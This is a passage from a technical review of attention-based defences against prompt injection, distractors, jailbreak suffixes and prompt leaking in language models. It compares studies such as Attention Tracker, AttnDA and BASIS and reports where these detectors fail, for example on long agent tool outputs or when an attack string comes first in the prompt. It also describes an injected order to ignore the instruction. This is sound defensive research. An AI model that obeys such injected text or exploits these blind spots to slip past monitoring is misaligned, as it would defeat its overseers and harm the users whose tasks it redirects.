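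The trigger-word test is the best evidence for shortcuts, because its control rules out the explanation that any inserted word would have the same effect. It also agrees with Fomin's finding that classifiers recognise the style of a dataset. A developer who fine-tunes a model against injections should therefore test it on harmless prompts with several questions, security vocabulary and unfamiliar subjects, as well as on attacks and a standard benchmark.

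### Rates that developers report

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection success rates for their own models in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. The developer chooses the attacks, the tasks and any additional safeguards. The rates usually apply to a whole product, so readers can't tell how much of the protection comes from training and how much from filters around the model.

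An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate per attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Rates from two developers are comparable only if both used the same attacks and allowed the same number of attempts. The same caution applies to outside tests such as *AgentDyn*, where the low rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from a single fixed template.

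## Does the model's attention move when an attack works?

Filters, votes and training all let some intruding text through to the model. In a transformer, attention is the only operation that carries information from one token to another, so any effect this text has on the answer must pass through attention weights. That makes attention a natural place to look for attacks and to try to stop them. But a defence of this kind needs more than that fact about transformers. It rests on five premises:

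1. When an attack succeeds, the model's attention shifts from the instruction or the relevant data towards the attacker's text.
2. The shift distinguishes attacks from harmless inputs, including in settings where the defender has not tried it.
3. The shift is part of how the attack works and not just a side effect.
4. Changing the attention back restores the right answer at a tolerable cost.
5. An attacker cannot succeed without causing the shift.

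A detector needs premises 1 and 2 but not premise 3, because a reliable side effect is enough to raise an alarm. A defence that changes the weights needs premises 3 and 4. Both also need premise 5 if the attacker knows about the defence. Premise 5 is hard to believe if the attention shift is only a side effect, because the attacker could then presumably remove the shift and keep the attack.

Premises 1 and 3 come before the others, because there is nothing to detect if attention doesn't move, and little point in moving it back if the movement does no harm.

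### Attention weights and attribution scores

An attention weight belongs to one head in one layer, while an attribution score concerns the output of the whole network. Two common attribution scores for a word *w* in a prompt *x* are

$$\text{gradient score} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_w} \right\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{deletion score} = \big|\,L(x \text{ without } w) - L(x)\,\big|$$

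where *L* measures the model's error and *e<sub>w</sub>* is the list of numbers that represents the word at the network's input. The gradient score shows how fast the error would change if those numbers changed slightly.

Attention weights and attribution scores can disagree. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a comma and 0.1 to the word "negative", but the number it takes from the comma is 0.1 and the number it takes from "negative" is 5. Multiplying each weight by its number, the comma contributes 0.06 and "negative" contributes 0.5, so the word has about eight times the influence even though it gets a sixth of the weight. An early layer can also copy information from "negative" to the full stop at the end of the sentence, and a later layer can then pick it up from the full stop without attending to "negative".

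Zhu, Wang and colleagues claim in *PromptRobust* that altered instructions make models shift their focus to the altered words and therefore answer wrongly. They support this with pictures of word importance, whose scores they call "attention by gradient" and "attention by deletion". A high score for an altered word means that some attention head attended to it, since the word could not otherwise have affected the output. But this doesn't show that any attention weight rose, because an unchanged weight applied to a different word also changes the output.

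The pictures also partly reflect how the altered words were chosen. An automatic search picked many of them because changing them made answers wrong, and such words will tend to get a high attribution score regardless of the attention weights. *PromptRobust* therefore supports premise 1 only indirectly.

### Altered words and spread-out attention

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured the weights themselves. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages with random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms or shuffled tokens, and gave them to the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. For each head, they calculated how widely its attention was spread, using the normalised entropy

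$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \log a_j$$

which is 0 if one token gets all the attention and 1 if all *n* tokens get the same share. They then compared the change in entropy with four scores for what each head does on ordinary text:

- The previous-token score is high if the head attends to the token just before the current one.
- The duplicate score is high if it attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token.
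- The induction score is high if it attends to the token that followed that earlier occurrence.
- The copying score is high if it makes the model more likely to output the tokens it attends to.

The researchers also used activation patching for random tokens and shuffling, which leave the number of tokens unchanged. They ran the model on the altered text but replaced one head's output with its output on the clean text, then measured how much of the lost performance this restored. The table gives the correlations at an alteration rate of 30%, with performance measured by how well the model predicts the text.

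| Head score | Spread of attention, random tokens | Spread of attention, shuffling | Recovery, random tokens | Recovery, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −0.467 | −0.670 | 0.147 | −0.011 |
| Duplicate | 0.218 | 0.559 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| Induction | 0.571 | 0.609 | −0.153 | −0.017 |
| Copying | 0.134 | 0.248 | 0.736 | 0.603 |

Attention spread out most in heads with high induction scores, plausibly because the alterations destroy the repetitions these heads respond to. But restoring the output of these heads helped no more than restoring that of others. Restoring heads with high copying scores helped most, although their attention had changed much less. The heads whose attention moved were therefore mostly not the ones responsible for the damage, which is evidence against premise 3 for altered words.

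This is only weak evidence, though. Patching replaces a head's whole output, so it can't separate a change in the attention weights from a change in what the head reads. Copying heads may also be more influential in general. The correlation with copying remained after a correction for each head's layer and the size of its parameters (0.733 for random tokens and 0.505 for shuffling), but Chan and colleagues don't claim that any type of head plays a causal role.

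The study offers even less evidence on premise 1. Entropy measures how widely attention is spread, but not where it goes. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the word "review" and 0.1 to a misspelled word, swapping the two weights leaves the entropy unchanged. For synonyms, which are closest to the most damaging attacks of 2023, the correlation with the induction score was only 0.329. The altered passages were also not attacks. Chan and colleagues did test one optimised attack, which damaged predictions more than random replacements at the same positions, but they did not measure attention under it. It is therefore still unknown whether attention moves further when a word-level attack succeeds than when it fails.

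### Distractors and wrong answers

*Lost in the Noise* makes the comparison premise 1 requires for distractors. It tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, on simple arithmetic questions that included irrelevant text that looked mathematical. For example, a question about owning a cat and a dog included a remark about the probability that the animals had certain weights. The model attended to the distractor far more when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

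This fits the premise, but the direction of cause and effect is unclear. Once the model treats the animals' weights as part of the problem, it will write about them in its reasoning, which requires attending to them. The high attention could then be a result of the mistake. Difficulty could also produce the correlation, if a model that hasn't found a way to solve a problem goes back over every part of it. The study also points out that a model may attend to a distractor to dismiss it. The evidence comes from only one model and one dataset.

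### Attention drift in prompt leaking

The largest comparison involving competing instructions is about prompt leaking, in which a user tries to make an application reveal the hidden instructions its developer wrote. This is not prompt injection, because the attacker is the user, but it is relevant because the model has to choose between two instructions. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 80% of 1,200 commercial applications leaked their hidden instructions. About half of the developers concerned had explicitly told the model not to reveal them.

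To find out why this fails, the researchers combined 10 hidden prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 attacks into 200,000 test cases for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They calculated the defence attention ratio

$$\text{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

where *A*<sub>def</sub> is the average attention the generated tokens give to the defensive instruction and *A*<sub>adv</sub> is the average they give to the attacker's request. By default, they took the weights from the last layer. In all three models, the ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded. Yang and colleagues call this attention drift.

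The difference was already present at the first generated token. This makes the result more informative than the one for distractors, because the model had not yet written anything that could draw its attention to the attacker's request. However, the successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, and a more forceful request might both attract attention and succeed for some other reason, which would produce the same correlation.

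The ratio also doesn't show how much attention is involved. It is 0.2 whether the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 or 0.002 and 0.008, though in the second case nearly all the attention goes elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues traced the drift through the steps of the attention calculation. The internal representations of the two instructions were about equally strong, a gap appeared in the raw scores, and the softmax widened it. But the raw scores in their table are very close. In Llama 2, about 1.5% of the attacker's tokens and 1.4% of the defensive tokens had a score of zero or more, with averages of 0.335 and 0.242. A difference of 0.09 multiplies a token's weight by only about 1.1, so a large gap in attention presumably comes from a few tokens with much higher scores. The cut-off at zero is also arbitrary, because adding the same number to every raw score leaves the attention weights unchanged. A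 token with a negative score can still get a large weight if the other scores are lower.

The researchers then trained a defence that draws attention back to the defensive instruction, and it reduced leaks. They also trained the same defence to produce refusals directly, so the reduction doesn't show that the drift caused the leaks. For injected instructions, the counterpart of attention drift is the distraction effect, in which certain heads attend less to the original instruction. Detectors use this effect as a warning sign.

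### Attacks that succeed from the start of the prompt

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports a counterexample to premise 1 from jailbreaks that add a machine-generated string to a harmful request. For successful attacks on five open chat models, the paper compares how much attention, on average, the tokens the model generated gave to the string and to the request in each layer. When the string came after the request, the later layers attended more to the string, as earlier studies had found. When the string came first, most layers still attended mainly to the request, although the attack had succeeded. Attacks with the string first succeeded on 35 of 100 requests for Llama 2 and 83 for Vicuna.

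The earlier layers attended more to the added string, but not in every case. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that attention is too narrow a measure of what drives the output, and that researchers should combine it with other internal signals.

Such an attack could work by changing how the network represents the request. A string at the start can do this because every token of the request can attend to it, but a string at the end can't, because no token can attend to later ones. The generated tokens may then pick up the string's influence by attending to the request. The measurement would miss this indirect influence because it covers only attention from the generated tokens. Eddoubi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the extra attention in the early layers.

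Position may also explain part of the result, because many heads favour nearby tokens and the last text in the prompt is closest to the answer. If so, high attention to a string at the end isn't good evidence of an attack either, since harmless text there might get just as much. Comparing successful attacks with failed attacks or harmless strings in the same position would settle this, but the study compares only successful attacks.

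The counterexample therefore rules out one version of premise 1, that a successful attack takes most of the attention in most layers. It could still be true that a successful attack takes more attention than a failed one in the same position. The prompt-leaking study supports this weaker version, because the attacker's request follows the defensive instruction in both the successful and the failed attacks. The weaker version is less convenient for a defender, because the normal level of attention then depends on where the text is in the prompt. A threshold set for text at the end of a prompt may miss an attack at the beginning.

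### Attention sinks

Attention can also move to an intruding text without moving away from the instruction. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that many heads give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, even when the researchers replaced them with line breaks. The usual explanation is that attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere. Such tokens are called attention sinks.

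Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the sink, 0.15 to the instruction and 0.05 to the data. After someone adds a distractor, the distractor gets 0.10 and the sink's share falls to 0.70. The shares for the instruction and the data don't change, so the instruction has lost no attention.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed nearly this pattern. They put irrelevant sentences such as "Computers are useful" before unfinished factual statements such as "The capital of Germany is", and examined 20 heads in each of five open models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the irrelevant sentence gained 0.09 and 0.10 of these heads' attention, while the start token lost 0.08 and 0.10. The words that name the relation, such as "capital of", lost at most 0.01. In Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL, the irrelevant sentence gained 0.23 and 0.25. Less than half of that came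 from the start token, and the relation words lost 0.09.

The attention taken from the start token seems to have done little harm, since the change in that token's contribution accounted for almost none of the support that the right answer lost in these heads. A defender who adds up the attention to an intruding text will therefore count some attention that previously had no effect. Measuring attention to the instruction avoids this problem, but would have shown little in Llama and Mistral.

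### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights help explain a model's output even before today's language models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older design, with a single layer of attention. On tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions, the weights correlated only weakly with attribution scores based on gradients and deletion. Shuffling the weights among the words often left the output almost unchanged, and Jain and Wallace could also construct very different weights that gave nearly the same output. They concluded that a picture of the weights does not explain why a model gave its answer.

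Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the constructed weights prove little, because a network learns its weights together with all its other parameters, and nobody had shown that it could have learned the alternatives. When they trained networks to use different weights, the results depended on the task. On some datasets, a network that gave every word the same weight did about as well as one with learned attention, so those datasets couldn't test whether attention explains an output. On others, a simpler network did better with the originally learned weights than with the alternatives, so the learned weights contained useful information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that an output can have more than one valid explanation.

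Premise 3 requires only that changing the attention changes the answer, so a defender doesn't need to settle what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment tests this more directly than their correlations do, because it changes the attention weights. Large differences in attention sometimes made no difference to the output, so the premise has to be tested rather than assumed. But a network with one attention layer is a poor guide to models with a thousand heads, where information can take many routes. The experiment has to be repeated on language models, with the heads and the intruding text chosen in advance.

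### Blocking ten heads' view of a distractor

Kukreja and colleagues ran such an experiment for distractors. To find the heads responsible, they gave each head *h* an intrusion score, averaged over *N* questions:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \,\max\!\big(0,\; c_i - d_i\big)$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the attention that the last token gives to the distractor. The head's direct contribution to the raw score of the right answer is *c<sub>i</sub>* without the distractor and *d<sub>i</sub>* with it. A head scores high if it attends to the distractor and supports the right answer less with the distractor than without it. The researchers excluded heads that retrieve answers from helpful text and kept about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total.

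They then stopped these heads from attending from the last token to the added context, and left the rest of the model as it was. The blocked attention then goes to the other tokens. If *P* is what the head took from the distractor, *U* what it took from everything else and *a* the distractor's share of the attention, the head's output changes by

$$-P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U$$

With *a* = 0.2, for example, the distractor's contribution disappears and the head's other contributions grow by a quarter.

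Blocking the ten heads recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy the models had lost to distractors on four tasks. The researchers had chosen the heads using simple factual questions and used the same ones for all four tasks. This is the best evidence for premise 3, but the average hides an odd pattern. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA, where each question comes with two useful paragraphs and the researchers added irrelevant ones.

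| Model | No added paragraphs | Four added | Four added, heads blocked | Eight added | Eight added, heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 44% | 44% | 18% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 40% | 42% | 24% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 50% | 46% | 22% | 52% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42% | 32% | 36% | 18% | 38% |

Blocking the heads recovered most of the loss with eight added paragraphs but almost none with four, even though three of the models had lost between 22 and 32 points with four. If attention in these heads caused the errors, blocking it should have helped in both cases.

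Chance may be part of the reason. On HotpotQA and PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, every accuracy without blocking is an even number of percentage points, as it would be in a test of 50 questions. With 50 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of seven points. Several accuracies with blocking are odd, which 50 questions can't produce, so the two sets of figures probably come from different samples. The paper also gives two values for the recovery on PubMedQA, 63.3% in its main table and 45.3% in an appendix.

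A more serious gap is that these accuracy results have no control. Kukreja and colleagues compared the ten heads with a set of 20 that included heads which retrieve helpful text, and blocking the 20 recovered only 30.5%. They did not report accuracy after blocking ten random heads, or ten others that attend equally strongly to the distractor. They also copied the last token's whole internal state from a run without the distractor, which recovered 97.6%. But this replaces the accumulated results of almost all the layers, so it doesn't show whether the harm came through the ten heads.

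They ran better controls on the factual questions, where they took the 20 heads with the highest intrusion scores and replaced their outputs with those from a run without the distractor. With distractors of about 100 tokens, this restored 22.5% to 73.6% of the right answer's lost raw score, depending on the model. Replacing the outputs of 20 random heads restored at most 3.7%, and replacing those of 20 heads that gave the distractor a similar amount of attention restored 1.0% to 3.5%.

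The last comparison matters most for a defence. Heads that attended equally strongly to the distractor did very different amounts of harm, so the amount of attention can't explain the difference. Some of the difference comes from how the heads were selected, since the researchers used the intrusion score to pick heads that had reduced their support for the right answer, but they tested those heads on new questions.

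Another test showed that what the heads read at the distractor's positions mattered even when the amount of attention barely changed. Kukreja and colleagues replaced what the heads could read there with material from neutral filler text. The right answer became more likely in three of the five models, although the total attention to those positions changed by no more than 0.005.

Blocking removes the distractor's contribution and amplifies everything else, and the researchers also measured these two effects separately. The table shows how much each effect in 20 selected heads changed the log-probability of the right answer with the long distractors. A change of 0.01 is a relative change of about 1% in the probability.

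| Model | Distractor removed | Everything else amplified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.022 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.016 | +0.029 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.064 | +0.035 | −0.016 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.051 | +0.013 | +0.064 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.156 | +0.139 | +0.277 |

In three of the five models, removing the distractor's contribution made the right answer slightly less likely. In Mistral, the whole benefit came from amplifying the rest. The effects are small outside GPT-2 XL, at most about 7% of the probability. It is hard to see how changes this small on factual questions could lead to a 57% recovery on longer tasks, though small effects may accumulate over many generated tokens, or blocking may work differently there.

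The small effect of removal makes sense because the distractor's own contribution hardly affected the raw score of the right answer, "Berlin", though it made words related to the distractor more likely. The score of "Berlin" fell because the same heads drew less support for it from the question. In Llama and Mistral, most of that loss came from the last token of the prompt. The attention that the distractor gained in these two models came almost entirely from the start token, so the attention weights on the question can't have fallen much overall. Apparently the content of the last token had changed before these heads read it.

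Some of the harm may come simply from adding text, whatever it says. When Kukreja and colleagues compared the distractor with neutral filler of the same length, instead of with no added text, much of the drop in a head's support for the right answer disappeared. A clear drop remained only for the long distractors in Qwen and GPT-2 XL. Any added text would be expected to weaken this support, because its tokens compete for attention in the softmax.

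A wider test covered all the attention heads in the middle third of the layers. In four of the five models, replacing these heads' outputs with their clean versions restored between 41% and 90% of the lost raw score. The long distractors had lowered the score by between 1.2 and 1.9 in these four models, but stopping the same heads from attending from the last token to the distractor raised it by at most 0.17. The distractor's influence had evidently reached these heads through other tokens. A similar indirect route could let an attack at the start of a prompt succeed while the generated tokens attend mainly to the request.

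Premise 3 is therefore partly right for distractors. Certain heads cause some of the harm, and changing their attention can sometimes reduce it. But two heads can give a distractor the same share of attention while only one weakens the answer, and a monitor that records only that share can't distinguish them. Kukreja and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs, so their experiment doesn't show whether the same heads matter when the added text is an injected instruction.

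## Detecting attacks from attention weights

An injected instruction should be the easiest attack to detect from attention weights, because it competes directly with the user's instruction. A detector can use this only if the weights differ reliably between attacks and harmless inputs. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the detector that most later studies extend or test on harder data.

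### The distraction effect and the focus score

Hung and colleagues looked at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first token of its answer from there. For each attention head *h*, they added up the weights that this token gives to the instruction *I*:

$$A_h(I) = \sum_{j \in I} a_{h,j}$$

In Llama-3-8B, certain heads attended much less to the original instruction when the data contained an injected one, and attended to the injected text instead. The researchers call this the distraction effect. It was larger for types of attack that succeeded more often, which supports premise 1 for injected instructions. However, the most elaborate attack combined techniques from several others, so it was presumably also longer, and longer text takes more attention whatever it says.

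The detector works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 30 random sentences, which serve as harmless data. The instruction is to say a random word.
2. The researchers make an attacked copy of each sentence by appending a short order to ignore the instruction and say something else.
3. They run the model on both sets and select the heads whose attention to the instruction clearly falls.
4. For each new input, a program averages *A<sub>h</sub>(I)* over the selected heads. This average is the focus score.
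5. The program raises an alarm if the focus score is below a chosen threshold.

In step 3, a head is selected if

$$\big(\mu_{\text{clean}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}\big) - \big(\mu_{\text{attack}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}\big) > 0$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction, and *k* is 4. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.60 on average for clean sentences and 0.20 for attacked ones. With a standard deviation of 0.04 in both sets, the difference is 0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08, so the head qualifies. With a standard deviation of 0.06, it is 0.36 − 0.44, so the head does not qualify.

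The table shows how *k* affected detection with Llama 3 on a benchmark from the company Deepset.

| Selection | AUROC | Approximate number of heads used |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.821 | 1,024 |
| *k* = 1 | 0.825 | 440 |
| *k* = 2 | 0.906 | 110 |
| *k* = 3 | 0.985 | 20 |
| *k* = 4 | 0.986 | 3 |
| *k* = 5 | 0.869 | 1 |

The default setting, *k* = 4, uses only about 0.3% of the heads. Most heads evidently add noise, but relying on a single head is also risky.

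With five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, which covers tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction, and 0.97 to 0.99 on the Deepset benchmark. On the same two benchmarks, ProtectAI's text classifier scored 0.69 and 0.90, and Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 and 0.75. Hung and colleagues call their method training-free. It needs no collection of real attacks, but it chooses attention heads using 60 sentences, which are a small training set.

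The Deepset texts come without instructions, so the researchers put the same dummy instruction before each one. They also tried other dummy texts with Qwen2. A meaningless string of letters gave an AUROC of 0.967, and the statement "today is tuesday" gave 0.965. In these tests, the detector can't have been measuring lost attention to an instruction, because there was none. More likely, a command in the data draws attention away from whatever text comes before it. If so, a harmless request in an email could also lower the focus score.

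### A sum in the paper and a ratio in the code

The published formula adds up the attention to the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee found that the released program instead calculates a ratio:

$$f_h = \frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I) + A_h(D)}$$

Here *A<sub>h</sub>(D)* is the attention to the data. The ratio leaves out the start token and the chat-format markers, which often receive most of a head's attention.

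The two versions can differ greatly when the data is long. Suppose an instruction has 20 tokens and an injected instruction has 15. The exponential of the raw score is 10 for each token in either instruction, 1 for each ordinary data token and 2,000 for the start token.

| Input | Sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless review, 50 tokens | 0.089 | 0.80 |
| The same review with the injected instruction | 0.083 | 0.50 |
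| Harmless document, 2,000 tokens | 0.048 | 0.091 |
| The same document with the injected instruction | 0.046 | 0.085 |

The sum falls by 46% and the ratio by 89% from the short review to the long document. A threshold of 0.65 on the ratio separates the two reviews but flags every long document. A separate threshold for long documents would help little, because the injected instruction lowers their ratio by only 0.006. The ratio works better on short data, where the attack changes it much more than it changes the sum.

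This example keeps the raw scores fixed, but a real head may concentrate on the instruction however long the data is. Hung and colleagues reported that length had little effect on the focus score in Llama 3. That result comes from one model and simple data, so it may not hold for the long records that agents read.

### Long tool outputs

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads injected instructions in its tools' output. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool output as the data. Graphics memory limited them to 51 samples from simulated banking and office-chat tasks. They corrected an error in the released code that shifted the boundaries of the instruction and data by one token. With the correction, the average AUROC on the Deepset benchmark was 0.97, close to the original result.

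On AgentDojo, the average over five models was 0.57, not much better than chance, and individual models ranged from 0.39 to 0.83. The AgentDojo inputs were much longer than the Deepset texts, and in Llama 3 the focus scores of attacked and harmless inputs largely overlapped. Results were better on two other agent benchmarks, 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.89 on LLMail-Inject, so the method does not fail on all agent tasks.

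Kawasaki and Lee then replaced the plain average with a weighted one, which they call AttnDA. It uses all the heads and adds up *w<sub>h</sub>f<sub>h</sub>*, with the weight

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{(1-\varepsilon)\,(v_{\text{attack}} + v_{\text{clean}}) + \varepsilon}$$

where *μ* and *v* are the mean and variance of the head's ratio in the training samples, and *ε* keeps the denominator away from zero. A head counts for more if its ratio changes a lot under attack and varies little otherwise. Its weight is negative if attention to the instruction falls under attack and positive if it rises.

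| Training data | Attention Tracker on AgentDojo | AttnDA on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Deepset | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| InjecAgent | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The last row shows that the attention weights contained information about the attacks, but Attention Tracker's rule did not extract it. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads attended to the user's task more during an attack than without one, and Attention Tracker never selects such heads. The selected heads can also behave differently on new data. Suppose attacks reduced two selected heads' attention to the user's task in the generated sentences, but in agent data one head's attention falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the other's rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The average stays at 0.5, so the detector misses the attack.

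The 41.7% figure is uncertain, because a quarter of the heads changed direction in more than a quarter of the repetitions when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the small training set. But the difference between AgentDojo and the other datasets is large. Heads that moved the opposite way held 27.1% of AttnDA's total squared weight on AgentDojo and at most 3.6% on any other dataset.

The score of 0.94 should also be treated with caution, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.84 to 1.00 and the test samples came from the same two simulated environments as the training samples. A company that trained AttnDA on its own agent's records might get a similar result on familiar attacks but, judging by the other rows, should not expect one from a detector trained on someone else's data.

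Reading the attention weights also takes memory, because efficient programs calculate attention without storing the full table of weights. Storing a table for every head raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens, and doubling the length of the input quadruples the size of each table. Both detectors use only the row for the last token, so storing just that row would probably solve the problem, but Kawasaki and Lee left this for later work.

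### Presence and influence

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, got a more favourable result by checking whether each attack had worked. A detector of presence finds injected instructions in the input, while a detector of influence predicts whether they will affect the answer. The difference matters because a model can recognise an attack and still obey it, or attend to an attack and still refuse.

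The researchers tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it with 2,000 attacks each and compared these with 1,000 harmless inputs in the same layout. A language model judged whether each response carried out the attacker's order, and a further check settled unclear cases. 800 of the attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma. The researchers finalised all the detectors before they looked at these outcomes.

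The table compares Attention Tracker with four methods that read activations instead of attention weights, showing the AUROC for successful and failed attacks. PIShield uses a linear classifier, trained to separate injected from clean prompts, on the last prompt token's activations at one layer. The exposure probe also reads the activations just before the answer, and is trained to recognise that an agent's latest tool output contained an injection. The role probe measures how closely the model's representation of the untrusted text resembles that of a system message. The J-lens translates activations into words the model might later use, such as "fake" or "injection".

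| Method | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker detected the successful attacks best, while PIShield did better on the failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise and therefore reject a blatant injection, while a subtler one may produce a weaker sign of recognition but influence the answer more. Attention from the last prompt token to the untrusted text measures that influence more directly, because the model has to use the text to obey it.

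This explanation is plausible, but the training goal alone can't account for the pattern. The exposure probe was trained to detect an attack's presence, as PIShield was, yet it did better on successful attacks. The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording. To get more successes, the researchers took some of the failed attacks and added text that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. These modified attacks make up 41% of the successes against Gemma, so Attention Tracker could have been reacting to the added text. But the added text can't be the main reason, because the modified attacks make up only 7% of the successes against Qwen, where the gap between successful and failed attacks is just as large.

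Detecting successful attacks matters more for blocking harm than detecting failed ones, but a failed attack can still be worth knowing about because it may show that someone has tampered with a document. When successful and failed attacks are both counted, Attention Tracker's AUROC in this study was only 0.794 for Qwen and 0.707 for Gemma.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kawasaki and Lee counted every injected instruction as an attack, whether or not the model obeyed it. If most injections in their AgentDojo samples failed, their low AUROC could reflect the weakness on failed attacks that Gupta and Tembey found. Gupta and Tembey's results suggest an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 even if every injection failed, which is higher than the 0.57 that Kawasaki and Lee measured. The difference could be due to chance, because the standard error of one model's AUROC would be about 0.08 even if all 51 samples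 were used for testing and split evenly between attacks and harmless inputs. Only part of the data was used for testing, so the actual standard error would be larger.

But the labels don't explain why AttnDA reached 0.94 when trained and tested on the same kind of data. The attacked inputs differed from the harmless ones, including any on which the attack would have failed. Averaging heads that were chosen on short sentences must therefore be part of the problem.

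The format of the inputs probably matters too. Gupta and Tembey's prompts explicitly mark the trusted task and the external content, and their examples are mostly short, whereas AgentDojo's tool outputs are long, structured records. The models are also about two years apart. Sorting the AgentDojo samples by whether the attack succeeded would show how much of the disagreement comes from how the samples are labelled. For now, the favourable result applies to short, clearly divided prompts and successful attacks.

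Both studies have ties to companies that sell AI security. Kawasaki works at HiddenLayer, which sponsored the research, and Gupta and Tembey both work at Operant AI. Neither study's main result obviously promotes a product. Kawasaki and Lee report that their own method transfers poorly, which makes that result more credible.

### Predicting whether an injection will work

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction between presence and influence to avoid rejecting inputs that the model could handle safely. It calculates the ratio *f<sub>h</sub>* for every head and feeds the results to two linear classifiers. The existence probe, trained on clean and attacked inputs, predicts whether an injected instruction is present. The breach probe, trained only on attacked inputs, predicts whether the model will obey it. BASIS rejects an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

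Attention Tracker and the existence probe both had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six open models in the study. The task seems to have been easy, since the attacks followed a few fixed templates and an existence probe trained on any one of them detected the other five perfectly.

Predicting whether an attack would succeed was harder. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary of the BASIS results, the existence score separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of only 0.707, while the breach probe reached 0.953. The two probes relied on largely different attention heads. For Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically used about 10 heads and the breach probe 100 to 300.

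The next table gives results for sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B. Qin and colleagues tested instructions of increasing strength, from L0 to L5, with 500 attacks at each level. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Instruction | Attacks that would succeed | Failed attacks that BASIS rejects | Successful attacks that BASIS lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 178 | 12.4% | 8 (4.5%) |
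| L1 | 265 | 8.9% | 19 (7.2%) |
| L2 | 43 | 9.2% | 9 (20.9%) |
| L3 | 50 | 6.2% | 6 (12.0%) |
| L4 | 0 | 0.2% | none to stop |
| L5 | 0 | 0.0% | none to stop |

Attention Tracker rejected every attack in this test, including those that would have failed anyway. BASIS let most of the failed ones through, so the model could finish the user's task. But the paper counts the successful attacks that BASIS missed as a share of all 500 attacks, which makes the miss rate look small when few attacks would succeed. With L2, the reported rate is 1.8%, although BASIS let through about a fifth of the attacks that would have worked. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application, since one wrong sentiment label does little harm but one wrong payment may do a lot.

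A low focus score is also limited evidence that an injected instruction influenced the answer. With L4 and L5, all 500 attacks failed, yet Attention Tracker flagged every one. An injected instruction can therefore draw enough attention to trigger an alarm without controlling the answer.

### Telling helpful instructions from harmful ones

A detector that reacts to any command will also flag a notice containing a request for an agent to confirm a payment. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a classifier with three classes: misaligned instructions, which conflict with the intended task; aligned instructions, which support it; and non-instruction inputs, which contain no relevant instruction.

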